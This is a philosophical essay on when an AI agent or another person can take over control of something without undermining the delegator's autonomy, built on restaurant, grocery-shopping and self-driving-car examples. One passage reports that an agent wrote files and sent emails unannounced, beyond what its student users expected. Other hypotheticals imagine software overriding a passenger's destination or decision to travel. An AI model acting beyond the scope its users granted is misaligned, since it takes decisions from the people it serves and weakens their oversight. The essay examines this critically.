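# Autonomy-Respectful Delegation: When an Agent System May Take Over Control from a Person

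## Autonomy, control and delegation

Autonomy-respectful delegation means handing control to another person or a machine while keeping one's own autonomy intact. Autonomy is a person's effective capacity to govern her life by beliefs and values that are her own. Philosophers have disputed the idea for centuries, and it is important in current arguments about medical consent, education and paternalism. Guidelines on artificial intelligence now regularly include it too, because people are handing over more and more to AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions for a user.

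Most handovers are far more ordinary. A woman at a restaurant gets a phone call and, as she steps outside, asks her friend to order for her. For the next ten minutes he controls what she will eat, but hardly anyone would say that she has lost some of her autonomy. Now suppose he orders lamb, and she hasn't eaten meat for twenty years. Or suppose she never asked him, and he ordered for her anyway while she was outside. Something different seems to have gone wrong in each case. When does a handover of control leave a person's autonomy intact?

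Engineers use "autonomy" in a different sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. A program that can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy in this sense if it runs all day unsupervised, even though it does not govern a life by its own values. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, argues that an increase in machine autonomy does not inherently reduce human autonomy. AI systems can damage human autonomy, for instance by manipulating people or closing off their options, but running without supervision is not enough to do so.

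### Control and its object

An object of control is whatever somebody controls: a car's speed, an inbox, a portfolio, a mood, or, in the restaurant, a meal. Control comes in several forms and in degrees. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, points out that it can be more or less direct. A driver controls a car's direction by turning the steering wheel, while a passenger can control it less directly by telling a cooperative chauffeur where to go. People can control their moods only indirectly, for example by putting on some jazz or going for a run. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in bad weather and when tired, whereas a poor driver does so only under good conditions.

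Nyholm then breaks control down into five aspects: whether the thing follows the person's values, wishes or instructions; how well the person understands it; whether they can monitor it; how precisely and easily they can intervene; and whether they can change or stop it. One person may have all five, but more often several people share them, so a handover rarely transfers them all. The woman on the phone can neither watch her friend order nor steer his choice, but she can send the plate back, and if he knows her well, the meal will still match her wishes.

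A different definition starts from the person's aims instead of the thing controlled. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook may bring in a great harvest and still go hungry. Lower-level goals serve higher-level ones, and a person can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. In the restaurant example, the woman wanted a decent dinner and time for her call, and she got both by giving up the choice of dish. So "she lost control" tells us very little about her autonomy unless we also know what she lost control of, at which level, and to whom.

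### Delegation and its neighbours

To delegate is to authorise another to decide or act in one's place on some matter. The person who hands over control is the delegator, and the human or machine that receives it is the delegate. The matter must already be the delegator's own. The woman can let her friend pick her dinner, but not the dinner of the man at the next table. The internal rules of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) likewise limit delegation to activities and decisions "within the authority of the delegator".

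Advice leaves the decision with the person who receives it. If the friend phones her, reads out the menu and recommends the risotto, she still chooses what to order. The line between advice and delegation is harder to draw with AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades them by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver accepts or rejects each proposal, and so formally receives only advice. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) observes that keeping the final choice over something an AI has produced does not by itself establish control over the action that it carries out. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), overseers who get too many requests to verify small steps may end up approving out of habit, and then hold only nominal authority. Someone who approves everything unread has in effect delegated the decisions,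 possibly without intending to.

Mere automation is different because it leaves the machine nothing to decide. A dishwasher, for example, runs a fixed cycle. More capable systems can also carry out work without making the decisions, and people seem to recognize this distinction. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much of the work an AI should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for their own sake, which is a reason to keep a task even when delegating it would not reduce a person's autonomy.

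The most complete handover of control is one that nobody can take back. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes a handover as delegation only while somebody keeps the authority to revoke or override it. In this sense, a car that the public calls autonomous is a delegate as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The plainer definition of delegation, authorising another to decide or act in one's place, leaves open whether an irrevocable handover counts. There is some reason to leave this open, because people occasionally want to prevent themselves from changing a decision later.

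Finally, someone can take control without any authorisation, like the friend who waves the waiter over. Cases with AI agents are often less clear. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, wrote files or sent emails without warning the students who were using it. The students had set the agent to work themselves, but it went beyond what they expected. *Assistant or Actor?* compares their reaction to that of pilots surprised by correct but unexpected actions of cockpit automation, which suggests that an unexpected action can be a problem even when it is correct. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, states that any delegation of decision-making authority to an AI should be explicit and intended, and should not in general happen secretly.

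### Two dimensions of autonomy

Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values and motivations be her own, not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency requires that she be able to act on them, which means having meaningful options in matters of practical importance to her life. A recommendation system that exploits a user's weaknesses may make his choices less authentic even if it leaves all his options open. A biased algorithm that keeps a patient from getting health care reduces her agency without changing her values. A delegate may likewise block what the delegator wants or, over the years, change what she wants. Prunkl adds that people who routinely outsource their decisions may lose the competence to make them.

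Harry Frankfurt and John Christman give different accounts of what makes a desire a person's own. On Frankfurt's hierarchical account, the person must identify wholeheartedly with the desire, wanting it to be the one that moves her to act. On Christman's historical account, it depends on how she came to have the desire and whether she would feel alienated from it if she reflected on it critically. Both accounts allow that a person can have desires that are not her own in this sense, such as an addict's craving. This leaves room for the notion of core values, the stable commitments by which a person judges her own goals and which she would not trade away lightly.

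Autonomy can concern a person's whole life or only a small part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general but, on some views, unable to control this one activity. Autonomy also comes in degrees. A handover may therefore reduce a person's autonomy over one object for one evening without reducing her autonomy over her life as a whole, and most of the cases worth debating are local in this way.

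### The final say, and a life that fits

The philosopher David Enoch draws a further distinction that bears more directly on delegation. He separates autonomy as sovereignty, having the final say over one's own affairs, from autonomy as non-alienation, living in line with one's own deep commitments. The political term "sovereignty" suits the history of the word "autonomy". Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, notes that "autonomy" originally named a right of states to administer their own affairs, and that English speakers extended it to individuals only in the nineteenth century.

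Having the final word over a choice and living by one's deep commitments usually go together. To separate them, Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, imagines that he is on a diet to which he is deeply committed, for the sake of his health, the people he loves and the work he wants to finish. He is served a fancy dessert and gives in. Nobody forced him, so he was sovereign over the choice, but eating the dessert goes against his commitments. If his son, who knows his weakness, instead takes the dessert away, Enoch's life goes more as he deeply wants it to go. But the son has also offended against Enoch's autonomy, certainly if Enoch protests, because Enoch no longer has the final word.

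*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) describes a smaller case that involves little besides sovereignty. A daughter worried about her father's health refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but once he insists, he should have the last say over the salt in his dinner.

Sovereignty and non-alienation overlap with authenticity and agency but are distinct from them. Authenticity concerns whether a person's values are her own, and non-alienation concerns whether her life follows them. Agency requires real options, while sovereignty concerns who chooses among them. For example, a prisoner who may choose freely between two bad meals has sovereignty over that choice but little agency.

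Enoch credits Daniel Brudney and John Lantos with first drawing the distinction, in different terms, in 2011. He developed it himself in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022). Mikhail Valdman, however, argued in 2010 that something close to sovereignty has no value at all. If he is right, the son did nothing against his father's autonomy, and the father's protest, though natural, has no basis in autonomy. That is hard to believe in the salt example. It is less hard to believe where letting the person decide would plainly wreck what she cares about most, as it would in some cases of delegation.

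### A working test

With these terms it is possible to write down an answer to the question from the restaurant. Call the delegator D, the delegate G and the object of control X. Then, as a working formulation:

> G's taking over X respects D's autonomy if X is autonomy-insensitive for D, or if D validly delegated X to G and G controls X in accord with D's goals and core values.

An object is autonomy-sensitive for a person when someone else's control of it can by itself diminish her autonomy. It is autonomy-insensitive when such control leaves her autonomy untouched, even if the control is wrong for other reasons. A delegation is valid when a competent person makes it voluntarily, with adequate information and a definite scope. There is accord when the delegate's control fits the delegator's goals and core values, which can conflict with each other. Taking control of an object respects a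 person's autonomy if the object is autonomy-insensitive for her, or if her delegation is valid and there is accord.

Parts of this have precedents. Prunkl uses the example of a friend who does the grocery shopping to argue that delegating does not mean giving up autonomy, so long as it is voluntary and based on informed consent. This is roughly the validity condition on its own. The accord condition resembles the first of Nyholm's five aspects of control, which is whether a thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions.

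In the restaurant cases, the lamb fails on accord, and the meal that the woman never asked for fails on validity, however well the friend chose. If he also moved her coat to another hook while she was outside, he took control of something of hers without permission, but this ordinarily wouldn't harm her autonomy because the hook is an insensitive object.

The test gives only sufficient conditions for a handover to respect D's autonomy. A stronger version would replace "if" with "if and only if", so that a handover would fail to respect autonomy exactly when the object is sensitive and either validity or accord is missing. Whether to accept this version depends a good deal on which of Enoch's two values one has in mind.

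Suppose the unasked friend orders exactly the dish the woman would have told him to order. Her life is in line with her commitments, so she is not alienated from it. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent, the fact that she would have agreed, can matter when the concern is alienation but not when it is sovereignty, because if a decision is hers to make, what she would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. So someone who cares only about non-alienation has reason to drop validity as a requirement, while someone who cares about sovereignty has to keep it. The reverse is true of accord. The woman who authorised her friend and got lamb chose to let him decide. Someone who cares only about sovereignty could blame the lamb on bad luck or a bad friend, and deny that it affects her autonomy.

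Validity and accord together might still not be enough. Enoch makes an argument that suggests this, though his target is nudging, the practice of steering people's choices by arranging their circumstances without forcing them. A man who keeps kosher but is easily tempted by bacon eats every day in a cafeteria whose owner places the bacon away from eye level to help him. He remains sovereign because he can still reach for the bacon, and he lives by his commitments because he doesn't. Enoch argues that the right link between the two is missing, since the man stays loyal to his values because of where the bacon is, and the full ideal would have him stay loyal because he decided to. An archer with excellent skills who hits the bullseye by a fluke falls short in the same way. The "because" here is explanatory and not just causal, since many causes, including the temperature of the room, feed into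 any choice.

Delegation can often supply the missing link. If the woman picked this friend because he knows what she eats, then her own decision is a good part of why she ate well. If she left the order to whoever was sitting nearest, and he happened to get it right, validity and accord may both be in place without the link. Still, it is hard to see who has failed to respect her. The test concerns offences against a person's autonomy, not every way of falling short of an ideal of autonomy.

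People who hand over too much pose a more serious threat to sufficiency. Someone might freely, rationally and with full information put nearly everything in her life under the command of another person, who then serves her values faithfully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers deny that a person under such constraint is autonomous, however voluntary her choice was. Their critics reply that this limits the word "autonomous" to ways of life the theorist approves of. The test as written fits the critics' view, but because it considers one object at a time, it may miss the combined effect of many handovers that are each harmless.

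Neither the person's own view nor an outsider's ranking of importance always correctly identifies which objects are sensitive. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) borrows Charles Taylor's contrast between hindering someone's religious freedom, which is a grave matter, and making them stop at a red light, which is not really a violation of autonomy. The contrast suggests that outsiders could identify sensitive objects by judging their importance. However, the salt is no more important than the red light, and it seems to become sensitive because the father insists on it. Insistence is not always enough either, since a driver cannot make red lights sensitive by insisting on his right to run them.

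Whether an act respects a person's autonomy does not settle whether it is right, all things considered. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that the duty to respect autonomy is weighty but can be outweighed. If the dessert would put the father in hospital, his son may be right to take it away, even though doing so violates the father's sovereignty. And if a man validly asks a friend to forge a reference for him, and the friend does it just as he would have wished, the man's autonomy is intact but both of them have acted badly.

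According to Laitinen and Sahlgren, AI systems are not moral agents and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. Instead, these systems are subject to norms about how things ought to be, and people, such as the designers and users, have the corresponding duties. To say that an AI agent respects its user's autonomy therefore means that its control leaves that autonomy intact. If its control undermines that autonomy, the person to blame may be whoever built the agent, whoever deployed it, or occasionally the user.

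## Valid delegation when a friend does the shopping

Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping. "Choose what you want," she tells him, and he buys either what he likes best or, ideally, what he thinks she needs. Prunkl argues that Sarah has hardly given up any autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask John and she doesn't have to eat what he bought. Prunkl holds that this is true as long as Sarah acts voluntarily and with informed consent.

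The case is reassuring partly because Sarah can still reject what John chooses. If he buys olives and she hates them, she doesn't have to eat them. When a friend signs a lease for her, she has much less room to refuse the result, so it matters a great deal whether she properly authorised him.

Prunkl thinks this reasoning applies to AI systems almost unchanged. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, warn that the growth of artificial autonomy may undermine human autonomy. Prunkl answers by considering authenticity and agency separately. On authenticity, an AI system can distort a person's beliefs through personalised manipulation, or it can help a doctor overcome her own biases. The effect depends on how the system is designed and used, and an unsupervised system could do either. On agency, an automated loan refusal can close off options that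 matter a great deal to the applicant, but it would close them off just as much if a clerk had to confirm it.

This argument rules out only an inherent trade-off, and Prunkl accepts that the risks to agency may become more pressing as AI spreads. Independence can also matter indirectly. Sarah could correct her instructions if John phoned from every aisle, but if he shops without calling, he can rely only on what she told him before he left.

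### Changing one condition at a time

The theory of informed consent in medicine gives a more detailed account of Prunkl's two conditions. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) hold that a person acts autonomously, roughly, if she acts intentionally, with enough understanding and enough freedom from controlling influences, and if she used her own values, or could have used them, to decide whether to act. A valid delegation also needs a definite scope, and arguably the delegator must be able to revoke it. Changing the shopping case so that only one condition fails shows what that condition contributes.

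Sarah must be competent to validly delegate the shopping. Suppose she has a high fever when she asks John to shop. She can say who he is and what he will do, but she cannot hold the matter in mind long enough to weigh it. John should probably still buy her some food, but he would be acting out of kindness and on a guess about her needs. If she complained later, he could not fairly answer that she had asked him to.

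How much competence a person needs depends on the decision. At the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health, an example DeGrazia and Millum give, staff assess whether someone can consent to research by asking about the particular study. Delegating a decision may therefore require less competence than making it. A man with early dementia may be unable to compare insurance policies but still know that his daughter is honest and good with money. The philosopher Ben Schwan argues that capacity matters because it makes two concerns more likely to support the same conclusion, roughly Enoch's concern for sovereignty and the concern that a choice be authentic, but that it is a poor test for autonomy. Sarah's case illustrates the difficulty, since her request for the usual groceries may fit her values exactly even though she is feverish.

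Now suppose that Sarah is well, but John has her spare keys and says he will keep them unless she lets him do the shopping. According to DeGrazia and Millum, a person makes a threat when he proposes to make someone worse off than she should be. They use this moral baseline, rather than how she would otherwise have fared, because of cases like that of a public pharmacist who withholds medicine until the patient pays a bribe. The patient is no worse off than before he came in, but he is worse off than he should be. Sarah is entitled to her keys, so John is threatening her, and his control over her food now rests on his power instead of her decision. If he had instead promised to water her plants if she let him shop, he would have made her an offer.

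Threats and offers can't be told apart by how much pressure they put on a person. A threat to spill water on someone's shoes is easy to dismiss, while hardly any parent could refuse an offer to pay for a child's chemotherapy. DeGrazia and Millum think that an offer compromises autonomy only if it leads a person to do something she would not do when thinking clearly.

Sarah's delegation is not informed if John secretly earns a commission from an expensive shop and buys everything there. She made a free and competent decision to let a friend choose for her, but she had no chance to decide whether to hand that choice to someone who is in effect a salesman.

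The delegation fails on scope if she says only, "Look after things for me this week." If John then buys food, cancels her dentist's appointment and gives notice at her gym, neither of them can tell whether he overstepped, because she never said which decisions she was handing over. Context limits "Choose what you want" to groceries, one trip and roughly the usual sum, though the words sound just as open. An AI agent may not pick up such limits from context, which is one reason for software permissions.

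Finally, suppose John agrees to shop every week on the condition that Sarah can never call it off. He does it well for months. Then she feels like choosing her own tomatoes, and he reminds her of the agreement. Her original decision was as good as before, but she no longer has a say in whether it should still stand. (Revoking is different from undoing. Sarah cannot unbuy last week's melon under any arrangement, but normally she can stop John from buying another.)

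Some delegations may be valid even if the person can't revoke them. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the example of Odysseus, who has his men tie him to the mast and refuse all his later orders to free him, because he knows the Sirens' song will enchant him. Dworkin thinks the men are fairly well justified in ignoring his pleas, since Odysseus wanted to guard against this change of mind. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements. But Odysseus bound himself for a short time, and only to guard against a danger he foresaw, whereas Sarah's agreement with John has no end and no such purpose.

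### Consenting to an act and letting someone choose

Medicine's standard for informing patients cannot apply to delegation unchanged. A surgeon tells a patient what he will remove, how, and with what risks, and if he removes something else, her consent does not cover it. Sarah, however, authorises purchases that nobody has described, because nobody has chosen them yet. If John had to read her the whole list and get her approval for each item, she would be making the choices herself instead of delegating them.

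Dworkin discusses a similar problem in politics. Citizens might rationally agree to let their representatives protect them from some of their own mistakes, but they would do so before anyone had proposed a specific measure. He calls this agreement a "more-or-less blank check" and concludes that it needs carefully defined limits. A definite scope serves part of the purpose in delegation that a description of the act serves in consent.

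The delegator also needs to know roughly how the delegate would act. Floridi and Cowls write that people considering whether to let an AI decide for them need to know what it would do in their place. Sarah has some idea of what John would do, because she has eaten at his house and knows he is careless about prices. With a program, she would need to know roughly how it handles unclear instructions and where it tends to go wrong. She wouldn't need to know how it works inside, just as she doesn't need to understand John's brain.

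The evidence is mixed on whether people choose their delegates on this basis. According to *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014), people who lack time and attention, or who know that they are poorly informed or biased, want to leave choices about health or retirement plans to an institution they trust. But in eight experiments with consumers, Steffel and Williams found that people delegated difficult decisions regardless of the other person's expertise, and did so to avoid responsibility for a choice they might regret. Wanting to avoid regret is an ordinary motive and does not make a request involuntary, but the finding means that we can't infer from Sarah's choice of John that she knew enough about him.

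All these conditions concern the circumstances in which a person decides, and some philosophers think that is not enough. Walker (2014), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, calls such accounts "black box" views because they count any choice as autonomous if the patient is competent, has the relevant information and is under no undue pressure. The same objection applies to valid delegation. Suppose Sarah has resolved to learn to shop and cook for herself, but keeps sending John out of habit. Her request meets all these conditions. The requirement of accord would rule it out if it covers whether John does the shopping at all, but not if it covers only what he buys.

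### Who decides to delegate

The best-known principle for delegating to AI also starts from medicine. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) observes that in medicine people most often lose their autonomy involuntarily, when they lack the mental capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI willingly cede some of their power to decide. It therefore proposes a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which humans always keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may cede a decision when overriding reasons, such as efficacy, outweigh the loss of control, but they should in principle be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

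The demand for overriding reasons seems too strict in Sarah's case. The groceries are hers, and merely disliking queues is reason enough to send John. DeGrazia and Millum quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that self-rule must include a right "to decide foolishly". The demand makes more sense for a hospital or a government department, whose decisions to delegate affect other people.

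Prunkl asks whether "humans" in the model means users, operators, citizens or everyone, and notes that each answer would lead to radically different demands on design and governance. When a bank lets software decide on loans, the bank, not the applicant, has decided to delegate and can override the result. This case satisfies the model if "humans" means operators, but not if it means everyone the decision affects.

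Whether to lend the money was never the applicant's decision, so nobody delegated a decision of hers without asking. She may still have a serious complaint. If the software wrongly turns her down, she loses options, and so some of her agency, and she may also have been treated unfairly. By contrast, if Sarah tells John to choose her flatmate's food as well as her own, she is delegating a decision that belongs to the flatmate, and Sarah's consent cannot make that valid.

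### When Sarah has no alternative

Prunkl also raises the harder problem of whether Sarah's delegation is voluntary if she cannot find the time to shop and has no choice but to ask John.

In an example from DeGrazia and Millum, a surgeon honestly tells a patient that he will die without an operation. She does not coerce him, even though he faces death if he refuses, as the victim of an armed robber does. She is not responsible for the danger he is in, and she proposes to make him better off than he would be without surgery. John is in the surgeon's position because he did not fill Sarah's diary. It would be different if he were her manager and had wrongly overloaded her with work so that she would have to let him run her household.

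A lack of alternatives does not by itself make a request invalid. A patient can validly consent to treatment even when it is the only one that would save his life. Sarah does have less agency this week, because agency requires meaningful options and she has few. But her workload causes that loss, and asking John probably reduces the loss.

John could still treat Sarah badly, for example by demanding half her wages for the trip once he realises that nobody else can help. DeGrazia and Millum describe researchers who usually pay volunteers several thousand pounds to be infected with malaria, but who cut the payment to £500 in an area of high unemployment because people there are desperate for paid work. They say that if this is wrong, it is because it is exploitative, meaning that one party takes advantage of another's vulnerability to get an unfair share of the benefits. John's demand looks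 wrong for the same reason. Sarah may still have validly delegated the shopping to him, because unfair terms are not the same as coercion.

If John does Sarah's shopping for years, she will come to depend on him. Prunkl expects people's dependence on AI to grow steeply too, but does not think this is necessarily a problem. People already depend on fire, electricity and one another, and if autonomy were the same as independence, hardly anyone would be autonomous. Theorists of relational autonomy, who study how social relationships shape and support a person's autonomy, have often made this point. DeGrazia and Millum add that someone too intent on staying free of other people's influence may miss out on relationships that involve relying on others.

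Prunkl judges a dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible. She does not say what makes it so, but the cases above suggest part of an answer. A dependence is suspect if the delegate wrongfully caused it or uses it to get unfair terms, or if the delegator has no way out. Suppose a woman who cannot walk to the shops relies on a neighbour who sulks whenever she asks for a brand he dislikes. If the council then sends her a paid carer whom she can instruct and replace, she needs as much help as before, but nobody can use her need to get their own way.

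A person who delegates a task must be able to end the delegation in practice. Floridi and colleagues warn that people who delegate important tasks to AI may become less able to monitor it and correct its errors, and that the loss of skills in fields like aviation and medical diagnosis could become dangerous when a system fails. The power to revoke is of little use to someone who can no longer do the task herself and has nobody else to ask.

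### Handing over everything

Sarah might give John control over her money, her work, her friendships and where she lives, as well as her shopping. Could such a broad delegation be valid? John Stuart Mill discussed an extreme version in *On Liberty* (1859), in which a person sells himself into slavery. Mill opposed almost all interference with people's voluntary choices for their own good, but he agreed with the law of his time that such a contract is void.

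Mill argues that a principle meant to protect freedom does not entitle anyone to be "free not to be free". He says we usually leave a person's choices alone out of consideration for that person's liberty. Choosing something is evidence that the person finds it desirable, or at least endurable. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose that justified letting him dispose of himself. His staying is also no evidence that he finds his position bearable, because he isn't free to leave.

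Dworkin thinks that part of this argument fails. The slave's later conduct is no evidence of what he wants, but the question is whether to let him make the contract now, when he is choosing freely and may be right about his own interests. Dworkin thinks the better reason for refusing is to preserve his liberty to make future choices. From this he draws the narrow principle that interfering with a person for his own good is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for him.

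Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, objects that such interference necessarily diminishes autonomy, even when it leaves a person with more options later. He understands autonomy as the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the consequences. The libertarian Robert Nozick likewise believed a free system would let a man sell himself into slavery.

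Their objection is strongest against physically stopping someone, and treating a contract as void is milder than that. The man may still serve his master every morning, but the master cannot hold him to it. The man loses the ability to bind his future self, and it is less obvious that autonomy includes that ability without limit.

How much control a person hands over is a separate question from how long she hands it over for. A novice in a monastery may obey the abbot in nearly everything, but as long as he can walk out, his staying is some evidence that he wants this life. A decision can also be hard to reverse without being sweeping. Dworkin gives the example of learning chess. He could predict that the game would take up some of his free time and be hard to give up, but this would not put his whole way of life at risk. He thinks it reasonable to take out a kind of insurance against decisions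 that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, and he considers each of these factors important.

Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery. He wrote that perhaps no engagement, except one about money, should leave a person with "no liberty whatever of retractation". He added that if you encourage someone to rely on an arrangement, you take on obligations to them. If John has given up his job to manage Sarah's affairs, she may owe him notice or compensation when she dismisses him, but she should still be able to dismiss him.

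A permanent handover of everything also conflicts with the condition of adequate information. In a passage on economics that Dworkin quotes, Mill says that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment holds when that judgment rests on actual, and especially present, experience, but not when she decides irrevocably for the distant future. At thirty, Sarah cannot know what John will choose for her at sixty, or what she will care about by then, even if John is completely frank with her.

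Some philosophers would still say that Sarah could remain autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Dworkin's later work the view that freedom concerns particular acts, while autonomy is a more global state of a person. On his account, wanting to be the kind of person who lives at another's command is compatible with autonomy. That may well be right about Sarah while she wants to live this way, and during that time, keeping the power to revoke the agreement takes almost nothing away from her. But if she stops wanting it and John can hold her to the agreement, she has neither the final say over her life nor a life that fits her commitments.

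## Which control matters in a car that drives itself

When John goes to the shops for Sarah, it matters whether she asked him to. Some kinds of control need no such request. Suppose Nora is riding to work in a self-driving car. On a wet bend, one wheel starts to slip, and the car's computer brakes that wheel for a fraction of a second. Nora never delegated this and may not know it happens, but it would be odd to say that the braking made her less autonomous. If the car instead drove her to the seaside because its software predicted that she would enjoy a day off, she would have a serious complaint, even if she did enjoy it.

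The same machine is in control both times, so asking whether "the car" leaves her autonomy intact is too crude. Engineers have come to a similar view. According to *Assistant or Actor?*, Parasuraman and colleagues argued that the right level of automation depends on the specific function, not on the system as a whole.

### From the wheels to the journey

Wheel slip is the easiest case. Nora cannot control it herself, because nobody can sense the speed of each wheel and correct it within hundredths of a second. She also has nothing to decide about it beyond wanting to stay on the road.

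Emergency braking is nearly as easy a case. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that driverless vehicles must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult a human. If a child runs into the road, Nora wants the car to stop. People might disagree about what the car should do in the rare case where it can spare a pedestrian only by endangering its passenger. But the pedestrian's life is also at stake, so that decision was probably never Nora's alone.

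People's preferences begin to differ over following distance. Nora was once in a pile-up and feels calmer with a three-second gap, while her colleague finds that gap irritating because other cars keep pulling into it. A good manufacturer would let drivers choose the gap. Still, if the car keeps a two-second gap without asking Nora, she loses a little comfort but does not seem to govern her life any less.

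Choosing a speed means trading off time, risk and energy. Most mornings Nora doesn't care how the car makes that trade-off, but on the day her father is dying she cares a great deal whether it does 90 or 110 on an open road where 120 is legal. Speed also puts other people at risk, so only part of the decision is hers.

The route usually matters only as a way to reach the destination. But Nora may want to go along the river, or to avoid the junction where a friend died. And if the software chose roads that pass a sponsor's cafés, someone would be using her trip for their own purposes.

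Nora's destination gives the car its task. Chai and Railton use a destination as an example of an end goal that a human sets from outside, while the machine forms sub-goals and plans to reach it. They note that driverless taxis would be useless if riders had to specify every action along the way. But if the car picks a different destination, it has replaced Nora's goal instead of serving it.

The last decision is whether to travel at all. Suppose the software keeps the car in the garage because it has calculated that she could hold her meeting by phone. She can call a taxi, but if every car in town ran the same software, she would be stuck at home.

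Roughly, the closer the car's control comes to the passenger's goals, the more it puts her autonomy at risk. Ranking decisions by how much they affect her welfare gives a different order. Emergency braking may save her life, and a choice between two cafés hardly matters, but she has a stronger claim to choose the café.

To test whether control of an object matters in itself, we can keep the outcome fixed and change only who decides. If faulty automatic braking injures Nora, she loses a great deal, including many of her options. But she would have lost just as much if she had braked badly herself, so the harm comes from the crash, not from the computer's control of the brakes. If the car takes her unasked to the café she would have chosen anyway, she may still object, as with the unrequested dinner order, that she didn't get to choose. Someone who cares only about non-alienation will reject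 that objection and count very few objects as sensitive in themselves.

### What makes an object sensitive

Four features might explain the pattern: how much the matter shapes a person's life, whether the right answer depends on her own values, whether she can undo the result, and whether deciding for herself is part of what makes the result good. For Nora on an ordinary day, they come out roughly like this:

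| Object of control | Shapes her life | Depends on her values | Can be undone | Deciding is part of the good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel slip | Only through a crash | No | No | No |
| Emergency braking | Only through a crash | Rarely | No | No |
| Following distance | No | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Speed | Rarely | Partly | Mostly | Rarely |
| Route | Rarely | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
| Destination | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Often |
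| Whether to travel | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Often |

Ranking the objects of control by reversibility puts them almost in the wrong order, because Nora can tell the car to turn round but nobody can take back a failure to brake. Still, people want reversibility. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten respondents preferred AI that asks permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if it works more slowly. They also wanted mistakes to be easy to undo. That is sensible to want from any delegate, because it limits the damage when the delegate is wrong, but it doesn't settle whose decision it was. A car that takes Nora to the gym instead of the café has interfered with her even if it turns back as soon as she protests.

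How much a matter shapes a life seems a better guide to its sensitivity, though an imperfect one. It explains why a choice of career is more sensitive than a choice of lane. But emergency braking can change the whole course of a life without being a sensitive matter, and the salt that Enoch's daughter would not pass to her father was sensitive even though it changed nothing in their lives.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults, who each rated nine tasks from a pool of 45 and said how much of each they would want an AI to do, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). People who thought a task's results mattered more to their long-term well-being or identity were no less willing to automate it. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling were less willing, by about 0.08 points for each point of worry. This effect was small, but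 it also appeared under a different statistical model. These results suggest that people keep a task for themselves more because they value doing it than because its results matter to them.

Wanting to keep a task is different from losing autonomy by giving it up. The researchers also adjusted for domain and task, so their figures mostly compare people rating similar tasks. Differences between domains may still reflect what matters most in a life. People most wanted to automate travel, with a mean of 2.40, and least wanted to automate mental health and emotional support, with a mean of 1.51.

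The best way to sort the objects of control is by whether the right choice depends on the person's own values. If Nora wants to stay on the road, an engineer can find the right way to control wheel slip for her and for everyone else. But nobody can find the right route for her without knowing whether she would rather drive along the river or arrive early. The line isn't perfectly sharp, because even for an emergency brake, engineers have to make a value judgment about how many false alarms to accept for each collision they prevent. But most passengers would accept a wide range of answers to that question, whereas they differ widely on where to go on a Sunday.

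However, dependence on values cannot be the whole explanation. A car could learn Nora's values, and if it always predicted her preferred destination correctly, this criterion would give her no reason to choose for herself. She might still want to choose, and explaining why requires the idea that deciding can be part of the good.

### Raz's independence condition

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed this idea most fully, in a theory of when one agent has legitimate authority over another. He called it the service conception, because an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it, and he returned to it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three conditions:

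- The normal justification condition: the person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority's commands than by not following them.
- The dependence condition: the authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh those same reasons.
- The independence condition: the matter is one where it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself.

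Suppose the car's software can predict better than Nora which of her friends would most enjoy a visit on Sunday, and bases its choice only on reasons that she has herself. The normal justification and dependence conditions then hold, but the independence condition may well fail, because a friendship consists partly of people choosing to see each other. A friend who learned that Nora visited because her car had picked him would have some reason to be disappointed. All three conditions hold when the software controls wheel slip, because getting around a bend safely is no better if Nora works the brakes herself.

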